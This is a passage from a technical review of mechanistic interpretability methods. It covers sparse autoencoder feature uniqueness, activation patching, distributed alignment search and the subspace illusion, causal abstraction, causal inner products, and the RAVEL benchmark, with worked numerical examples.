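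Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary of the same kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features per text, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least 2K active features for a single text.

The proof excludes the case of the blue square, where one latent replaces two, because it also requires features to combine freely and vary in strength. If blue can have strength 3 while square has strength 1, a latent halfway between the two directions no longer matches their sum. The theorem therefore shows that features are unique if they vary independently enough. It doesn't show whether the features in a real model do, and some, such as "short" and "starts with S", clearly don't.

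A further theorem, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries too small to hold every feature. If the number of active latents is right, such a dictionary should still recover the most common features, and a larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth is a hundred times rarer than the first, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, the autoencoders recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

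Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained autoencoders on 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have matches in all the larger ones. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents had such matches for one model and 69% for the other.

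The threshold for a match was again a cosine of 0.7, which is lenient. A latent halfway between "blue" and "square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for "blue". Comparing when latents are active is a stricter test in this case. If a third of all objects are blue and a third are square, independently, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5. Peng and colleagues also made this comparison, with a threshold of 0.7, and 60% and 66% of the latents still had matches at every larger size, so their result doesn't depend on counting combinations as matches for their parts.

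The second prediction is that autoencoders trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Across pairs of datasets, between 26% and 59% of the autoencoders' directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for PCA. This is stronger evidence than repeatability across seeds, because PCA is also repeatable, but its directions depend more on the particular data.

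The third prediction, about splitting, is that a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should come back when the dictionary is large enough. For one of the two models, the table shows the share of examples with each two-letter beginning that activated the "starts with a" latent.

| Latents in the dictionary | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
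| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the cases the general latent missed, much as latent 1085 covered "short". In the largest, the general latent covered nearly every case again, alongside the specific latents. The largest dictionary also had more active latents per text, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so too much sparsity may have been its main cause.

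They suggest that latents in smaller dictionaries are often "molecules", or mixtures of the basic features, which would explain why the Einstein latent seemed to have parts. If so, these mixtures should separate in a large enough dictionary, and there is some evidence that they do. The typical cosine between latents for different beginnings that start with "a" fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in one of 131,072. But the researchers identified the supposed mixtures by treating the latents of their largest dictionary as the basic features, and an even larger dictionary might divide those too.

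*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a conference abstract on the same theory, adds that different embedding models should share features. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents with closely matching activations in the two largest dictionaries, which is only about 8% of each dictionary.

These tests did not include the residual stream of a text-generating model, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption and Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable latents. Peng and colleagues call testing it a natural next step.

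### Better methods, shared subspaces or several good descriptions

If the theory is right, dictionaries should disagree less as methods improve. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their latents, which seems to conflict with this prediction, but the number of shared latents can rise while the percentage falls. In their two main experiments, the shared latents were 42% of 32,768, or about 14,000, and 30% of 131,072, or about 39,000. The experiments used different models, so this isn't a measured trend, but it shows that the number of shared features can grow even as more latents appear in only one dictionary.

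The right sparsity is harder to settle. Peng and colleagues found that too few active latents cause splitting, but both studies of random seeds found that more active latents make a dictionary less repeatable. In GPT-2, raising the number from 32 to 80 per token increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. Some number may avoid both problems, but nobody knows in advance what it is for a given model. Gerasimov and colleagues had some success with another approach, in which they pooled latents from many seeds, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

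Even if the latents in two autoencoders were active on exactly the same inputs, their directions could still differ. Peng and colleagues show this for features that form a hierarchy. In the earlier example, the activation of "short" equals both 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1). In both versions, one latent is active on every S-word and the other only on "short". But adding more of the "short" latent also reduces the S component in the second version, which it doesn't do in the first.

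Gerasimov and colleagues suggest instead that some latents do not reappear because autoencoders find the same subspace, such as a plane, but different directions within it. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably recovered the 80 features outside the plane. The 20 inside it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the autoencoders did find the plane itself. A position in a plane is given by two numbers, which are often not enough to tell which of the 20 features produced it.

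In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one dictionary lay in roughly the same region as those of another. But by the team's measure, that region took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal. More persuasively, the team still found close agreement when they compared smaller sets of the most important dimensions. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way. It also doesn't mean that only subspaces are real, because about half of the latents in the same dictionaries reappeared individually almost every time.

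Paulo and Belrose prefer to regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose its size to suit the task. This advice is sensible when choosing between one latent for the letter L and two for "L" and "l", since either could be useful and the model may well represent both distinctions. It is less helpful for latent 6510. A dictionary that makes an exception for "short" reconstructs the activations just as well as one that doesn't, and it does better on the autoencoder's training objective because it is sparser. Chanin and colleagues could tell that the model itself didn't make this exception only by switching off latents and measuring the effect on the answer.

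## How can one show that the network uses a feature?

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature during a run and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's meaning. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. Activation patching copies a value from a run on one text (the source) into a run on another (the base). Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the "desperate" vector.

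These interventions can give conflicting results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that takes in a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Without intervention, the output is 1.

| Hidden number | Can a probe read x from it? | Output after setting it to 0 | Output after copying it from the source run | Output after adding 1 to it |
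|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | yes | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The first number contains x, but no later computation uses it. The second is always 0, so ablating or patching it changes nothing, yet steering it changes the output more than steering the third number does. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction.

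### Necessary, sufficient or merely influential

If an answer disappears when we ablate a component, that component was necessary for the answer in that run, provided the replacement value did not itself disrupt the network. If patching a component produces the answer we predicted, its value was sufficient to change the answer in that setting. Neither result implies the other. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply a name. Ablating one head changes nothing, but copying one head's value into a run where neither supplies the name restores it. If the network instead needs both heads, ablating one removes the name, but copying only one does not restore it. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse testing for both necessity and sufficiency.

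GPT-2 can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". To do this, it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, tried to change this information in single attention heads of one layer, but the answer never changed as predicted. When they intervened on the layer's combined attention output, the answer changed as predicted in about 48% of cases, so testing only one head at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

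These results also apply only to the kinds of text that the researchers tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model refuse requests. An experiment can show that it causes refusals on the test prompts, but not that it will do so when someone tries a new way around the model's safeguards. They also say that claims about what would have happened on one prompt are largely impossible to verify. This seems too pessimistic, because we can run a network again on the same prompt with one change. The harder problem, which they also raise, is deciding what else to hold fixed.

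Steering is a poor way to judge whether latents are real features, because it measures how well they control the network's output rather than whether the network uses them. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways of steering Google's Gemma 2 models towards a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoder latents did worse than a direction made by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. These results are a good reason to use other methods for steering, but they are weak evidence about whether latents are real features, since prompting worked best without identifying any internal feature.

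### Testing a whole algorithm

We can read all of a network's weights and activations, so in one sense we already know why it gives each answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simpler algorithm is also a faithful account of what the network does. They represent the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment pairs each variable with a part of the network's activations. If the algorithm is a faithful account, changing a variable should have the same effect on the answer as changing the activations paired with it.

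Suppose a network must output whether a price is between $2 and $5. One possible algorithm computes two variables, L (1 if the price is at least $2, otherwise 0) and R (1 if the price is at most $5, otherwise 0), and outputs "yes" if both are 1. A base price of $7 gives L = 1 and R = 0, and a source price of $1 gives L = 0 and R = 1, so the output for each is "no". An interchange intervention on R keeps L from the base but takes R from the source. Both variables are then 1, so the algorithm outputs "yes".

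A different algorithm might compute a single variable, "the price is in range". That variable is false for both prices, so swapping it would leave the answer at "no". If some part of the network behaves like R under the swap, that is evidence for the first algorithm over the second.

Now suppose the network stores the variables as two hidden numbers, h₁ = L + R and h₂ = L − R. Its later layers compute (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The base activation is (1, 1) and the source activation is (1, −1). If we copy the first number, the second or both, the output is still 0. But R lies along the direction d = (0.71, −0.71). The base activation has a dot product of 0 with d, and the source activation has one of 1.41. To swap R, we add the difference times d to the base activation:

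(1, 1) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71) = (2, 0).

The output is now 4/4 = 1, or "yes", as the first algorithm predicts. Swapping individual neurons would not have shown this because each neuron mixes L and R.

Researchers repeat such swaps on many pairs of inputs and measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A perfect score on every possible swap would show that the algorithm and the network respond to the swaps in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can fit the same network, so even a perfect score would not rule out other algorithms.

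### Learning the direction

In a real network, nobody knows d in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns d from examples. DAS rotates the activation space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between the base and the source, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation so that the network's answer matches the algorithm's more often.

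Researchers originally had to choose the number of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made this choice part of the training and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to determine whether an amount fell between two prices, similar to the example above. The study compared four candidate algorithms and found good alignments for those that check the amount against the two limits with true-or-false variables. Wu and colleagues report an accuracy of around 85% for this work, even on tests outside the training domain. Guessing would score 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The algorithm therefore captures much of what Alpaca does, but about one swap in seven did not give the predicted answer.

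Even a perfect alignment may not identify a basic unit of the network. The first DAS study found perfect alignments for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. The researchers could break the representation of entailment down into representations of the individual words, but not the representation of equality. The entailment result resembles Olah's local code, where "red" was only a group of neurons the experimenter had put together.

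### The subspace illusion

Because DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answer, it may find one that the network does not normally use. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the first hidden number varies with x but does not affect the output, and the second affects the output but never varies. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines them. Patching along it from the run on 5 into the run on 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number, which carries x to the output, gives the same result.

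The first number makes the source and base runs differ along this direction, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the second number. Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected and the second dormant. They argue that directions like this are common inside MLPs. In GPT-2, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output. Some of these dimensions probably vary with the feature a researcher is looking for.

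They tested this on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had identified heads that record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this record to determine which name the model predicts. An MLP between them seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained one DAS direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, then patched in the opposite name order to make GPT-2 predict the wrong name. The table shows how far the average preference for the right name fell, where 100% means it disappeared.

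| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

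The learned direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Makelov and colleagues found further support for it by calculating, without DAS, which direction most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names. Patching along that direction reduced the preference by 111.5%.

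Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the third number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries x. Part of that number's direction also has no effect on the output. Removing this part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject the right direction.

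This calculation depends on using a shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output reaches 5 again, but the misleading direction then passes the test too. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves the same direction. The network is therefore poorly suited to trying out the test, though it still illustrates the illusion well.

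Wu and colleagues make the stronger general point that activations produced by ordinary text usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore. A direction the network uses can therefore have a disconnected part. This makes the drop in effect from 46.7% to 13.5% less decisive than it looks, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP failed to weaken the preference for the right name.

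They also interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and warn that the preference measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers this to 0.5025, the measure falls by about half but the answer stays the same. However, GPT-2 favoured the right name much more strongly, by odds of about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% fall in the measure reduces such odds to about 6 to 1. Several components share this task in GPT-2, so we would not expect changing one of them to reverse many answers.

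Makelov and colleagues reported the same illusion for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that this experiment used DAS to learn each direction from a single pair of facts, then tested the direction on the same pair. This is a fair criticism, since such a direction may only force one particular answer.

### When a part does more than the whole

In the tiny network, two different directions can each raise the output by 4, but patching all three numbers together also raises it by only 4, because the remaining perpendicular direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), lowers it by 4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves more generally that if we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only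 if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

One example comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". Replacing a positive review with a negative one, or the reverse, changes the odds of the two words. Copying the model's entire layer 10 activation at the review's verb from one review to the other produces only 9% of that change, but copying just the part along a DAS direction produces 86%. In one training run, nearly all of the effect came from pairs in which the source review, the one copied from, was negative. In the other half of the pairs, copying along the same direction produced only 3% of the change, a difference that an average over all pairs would hide.

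Tanyel and Ayvaz blame such results largely on how researchers train DAS. Cross-entropy, the usual objective, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer even after the direction's effect exceeds that of replacing the whole input. They tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In 1,124 cases, some direction could have a significantly larger effect than replacing the input, and DAS found such a direction in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS's direction ranged from 1.64 to 3 times the whole-input effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole-input effect, it typically came within 3%.

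This second result shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the training objective, so a larger effect is not by itself better evidence. It does not show that the new directions are the ones the network uses, because they were trained to have an effect of that size. Copying the whole activation is a useful reference because it involves no learning.

However, copying part of an activation can legitimately have a larger effect than copying the whole. In the price example, copying only R correctly gives "yes", but copying the whole source activation gives "no" because it also copies L, which cancels the effect. The reference works best in tasks like Tanyel and Ayvaz's, where a successful swap should produce the source's answer. In the task about Mary and John, both name orders have the same right answer, so the residual-stream direction may have had a larger effect than the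 whole stream for a legitimate reason.

### Activations the network never produces

When we patch the misleading direction in the tiny network, the second hidden number becomes 2, but it is 0 in every normal run. We then measure how the network responds to an activation that no input could produce. Setting a component to zero or adding a large steering vector can cause the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such changes pernicious when they activate hidden pathways that affect behaviour.

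In language models, attention can provide such a pathway. In the movie review, the DAS direction made the last word attend more to the verb, so the model used information from the verb that it would otherwise have mostly left unused. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its values from the base run, nearly all of the extra effect disappeared. Across 18,221 sites in six small models, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the amount by which the effect of DAS exceeded that of whole-activation patching, but only about 10% of the effect of whole-activation patching.

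Wu and colleagues would still regard a response to an unusual activation as a discovery about the network's causal structure. This is reasonable if the question is what the network can do, which someone who wants to steer it may need to know. However, such a response does not show which features the network used on ordinary text.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find only variables that lie along directions or in flat subspaces. Some representations may have other shapes, and finding them would require a more flexible map between the network and the algorithm. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm for a task will fit almost any network that solves it.

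The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task.

The price example shows why such a map can succeed even if the network never calculates R. If an activation preserves the whole input, the map can recover the price and the limits and calculate R itself. After the swap, it can produce an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Critics raised the same worry about nonlinear probes, but this map can control the network's output as well as read its activations.

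The experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models to test an algorithm for the task about two names. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm to trained models too small to solve the task. On another task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both matching or both mismatched, flexible maps scored over 80% on a random network.

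These results mean that high interchange accuracy is weak evidence unless the same method fails on a random network. Some flexible maps can still be useful, because the theorem proves that a perfect map exists, not that training can find one from limited data. One of the algorithms in the experiments never scored much above 50%. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Restricting the map to rotations therefore helps, but researchers must then assume much of what they want to discover about how the network stores information.

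Benchmark scores can have a similar problem. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compared methods for locating an algorithm's variables in a network. DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, benchmarks of this kind rank methods by how strongly or how often an intervention produces the predicted answer. DAS is trained to make interventions produce that answer, so its lead may partly reflect its training objective.

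### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the score for "Mary". A later head, B, adds nothing when A's contribution is present, but adds 2 when it is missing. If we ablate A, the score falls only from 3 to 2. We might conclude that A contributed 1, although it contributed all 3 in the normal run.

According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found this kind of backup behaviour in large language models. After an ablation, later components that were normally inactive on the task became active. A researcher who looked only at the final answer could wrongly conclude that the network had not used the ablated component.

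This is another form of Stich's problem about Clouseau's two beliefs. In the network, we can hold B at its normal value of 0 while we ablate A. The score then falls by 3, which is what A contributed in the original run. Ordinary ablation, which lets B change, measures how well the network performs without A. Which measurement to use depends on whether we want to explain an answer or prevent it.

Holding later components fixed may create a combination of activations that the network would never produce by itself. We also need to know which components to hold fixed. If we hold everything after A fixed, we block any effect that A normally has through later layers, and may underestimate A's contribution.

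### What causal claims assume

Because of problems like these, some researchers want papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish showing that an intervention had an effect from showing that the effect identifies a particular mechanism. They list assumptions that researchers typically need to show the second.

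| Method | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal route; the patch does not activate a dormant route; the measured output reflects the property in question |
| Sparse autoencoders | The latents match the model's own features; each latent is indivisible and has one meaning; no relevant feature is missing |
| Causal abstraction | The match between variables and activations survives interventions; the search has found a real match rather than an artefact of training |
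| Probing with ablation | The representation lies in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept |

Lin and Liu want authors to say why they find each assumption plausible, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues want claims that a steering direction represents a concept to be backed by evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text and that changes to it combine properly with the model's other computations. If steering works only on the original test prompts, it shows only that the direction can control the model's output on those prompts.

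In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found that none had a section on these assumptions. They report the same result for a larger set of 30, but the people who coded those papers saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have known whether the main texts had such a section. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They caution that this partly reflects unsettled terminology, since a word such as "encodes" may mean only that a probe can decode something.

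A claim may need only some of the assumptions in the table. A researcher can show that an attention head affects GPT-2's choice between "Mary" and "John" without having found every other head that does so, but a researcher who claims to have found the complete mechanism needs to have found them all. Similarly, a latent can affect an answer even if it is divisible, but a researcher who calls it one of the model's basic features has to show that it isn't divisible.

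## Can one feature be changed while the others stay as they are?

An intervention can show that a network uses a feature and still change several others. DAS, for example, looks for a direction that produces the right answer to one question, and its usual training includes no penalty for changing the answers to other questions.

People use "separable" in two senses. In the first, which is about language, two properties are separable if a text can have any combination of them. For example, a text can be about a man or a woman, in English or in French. The second sense is about a network, where gender and language are separable if we can change the network's representation of gender without changing what its representation of language does. Properties can be separable in only the first sense. In the dense code for coloured shapes, every colour can go with every shape, but no fixed change to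 the neurons alters only the colour. Properties can also be separable in only the second sense. The word "short" always starts with S, but if a network represents being the word "short" and starting with S along perpendicular directions, an experimenter can remove either one and leave the other.

### When directions overlap

Suppose two features have directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.3, 0.954), whose cosine similarity is 0.3. For the activation (2, 1), the first reading is 2 and the second is 1.55. A push of 5 along a raises the first reading to 7, as we intended, but also raises the second to 3.05. This shift is the size of the push times the cosine:

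5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

We can avoid the shift by pushing in a slightly different direction. Adding (5, −1.57) also raises the first reading by 5, but this vector is perpendicular to b, so the second reading stays at 1.55. The best direction for changing a feature can therefore differ from the best one for reading it.

This correction needs spare dimensions, because the push must be perpendicular to the reading direction of every feature we want to leave alone. In two dimensions, a third feature would normally make that impossible. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so we usually can't change one reading without changing at least one other.

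### Causally separable concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output. Gender and language qualify because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian don't, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

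Their theory covers the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text x into a vector λ(x), and it has a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and similar differences all point the same way, we can use that direction to measure gender. To make the output more feminine, we add a vector to λ(x). This leaves the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged only if the vector is perpendicular to γ("King") − γ("king").

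However, we could change the angles between the reading directions without affecting the model's behaviour, by skewing all the word vectors and changing λ(x) to cancel the effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) says that versions of the hypothesis that concepts are directions differ in which representations they treat as the same. To call two directions perpendicular, we have to choose an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, such as the ordinary dot product.

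Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They prove that if such an inner product exists and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, each concept's reading direction corresponds to a vector that, when added to λ(x), changes that concept and leaves the odds for every concept causally separable from it unchanged. In the two-feature example, this inner product would turn the direction a into a vector that points the same way as the corrected push (5, −1.57), though its length may differ.

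To estimate the rule, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the model's vocabulary, its value for one concept tells us little about its value for a causally separable one. Learning that the word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In effect, the formula rescales the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions, an operation called whitening, and then takes the ordinary dot product. The assumption allows a whole family of such rules, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for picking this one.

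They tested it on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, such as gender, capitalisation, verb tense and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated rule. The exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as two about verbs or two about languages. Capitalisation also overlapped with some language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

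They then took texts that should continue with "king" and added the gender vector. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. The log-odds are linear in λ(x), so this test measures the same kind of inner product again and is less independent evidence than it seems. The separation was also imperfect. For the text "Long live the", "Queen" was more likely than "queen" before the intervention and after adding a small multiple of the gender vector, but less likely after adding a larger one. The theory predicts that adding the gender vector doesn't change those odds.

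### Would nonsense concepts pass too?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, argues that near-perpendicular concepts are a trivial result of whitening and high dimensions. Its tests used code from a later paper by Park's group on hierarchical concepts. Joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects gave similar results, as did untrained word vectors. Random directions in LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions barely overlap, so we would expect even meaningless concepts to be nearly perpendicular.

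Some of the overlap between related concepts may be equally unsurprising. Even if the vectors for a French word and its German and Spanish translations were all perpendicular to each other and equally long, the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish differences would have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the same French vector.

The objection undermines the claim that training has organised concepts in this way, but it does not show that changing one concept disturbs the others. If most directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, it is easy to change one concept alone at the last step, whether or not the model treats the concepts as separate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. That may be right about the linear readout, but made-up concepts could pass the same test. The direction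 shared by many word pairs is better evidence of something learned, since random vectors would not have one.

The method also needs concepts that single words can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no specific pairs of words correspond to truthfulness, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts. Desperation would raise similar difficulties. In LLaMA-2 7B, at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular under any inner product, so a larger set of mutually separable concepts couldn't satisfy the definition exactly.

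### Perpendicular directions can still interact

According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), causal separability motivates an ideal setting in which steering is "lossless and safe". Perpendicular directions don't guarantee this when steering happens before the last step, because later layers are nonlinear.

Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later neuron subtracts the first feature's value from the second's and outputs zero if the result is negative. For the activation (0, 3), the neuron outputs 3. Adding 5 along the first direction changes the activation to (5, 3). The second feature's value is still 3, but the neuron now outputs 0, so the second feature no longer has any effect through that neuron.

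The rescaling steps in language models can also make perpendicular features interact. In a simple version, the model divides an activation by its length before passing it to the next component. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so the next component receives (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 along the first feature's direction changes the activation to (8, 4), which has length 8.94, so the component receives (0.89, 0.45). The second feature's value has fallen by almost half, although only the first feature was changed before rescaling.

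Park and colleagues say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for features. When we change a feature in those layers, we have to measure the side effects in the model's behaviour, because an inner product alone can't rule them out.

### Moving Paris to Asia

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring such side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

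Suppose a researcher thinks a certain subspace represents which continent a city is in. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the activation's component in that subspace with the component from a text about Tokyo. If the subspace represents the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the subspace represents only the continent, the answer should still be "French".

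The Cause score is the share of answers about the target attribute that change to the new value. The Isolation score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The benchmark averages the two:

score = (Cause + Isolation) / 2.

An intervention that does nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause score is 0 and its Isolation score is 100% on questions the model already answers correctly. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on cities and other entities that were not in the methods' training data, and on new wordings of the questions.

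| Method | New entities (%) | New wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe trained to remove the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

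The best method, DAS with a penalty for changing other attributes, scored clearly higher than choosing neurons, which supports the view that features are spread over neurons. But its score was still much closer to that of doing nothing than to that of perfect separation. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below doing nothing, perhaps partly because its reconstruction errors can change answers on their own. Huang and colleagues also chose its latents with a linear classifier, so the method was not trained on the effects of interventions.

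Later autoencoders scored higher under a different procedure. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, uses interventions to train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on this test, autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation, an average of 0.717. We can't credit the improvement to the autoencoders alone, because the model and the method of choosing latents also changed.

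The benchmark also misses some faults in a dictionary. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces feature splitting and absorption, but autoencoders trained with it scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary ones. This may be because the mask can select a general latent together with the latents that cover its exceptions.

Separability also depended on the layer and the attributes. With the best method, the Isolation score for a city's country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama 2 to 0.8 at layer 16. Language and continent could change separately, but country and language could not, and neither could latitude and longitude. All five methods that used labelled attributes or interventions had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the model or the test data than from any one method. Huang and colleagues say that full separation may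 be impossible for some attributes.

### Training a network for isolated changes

If overlap causes side effects, we could train a network to have less of it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) try this in *Superposition Without Interference?*, using the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable depends on its causes, and the principle is that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others or give us any information about them. For example, replacing a car's engine doesn't change how its brakes work.

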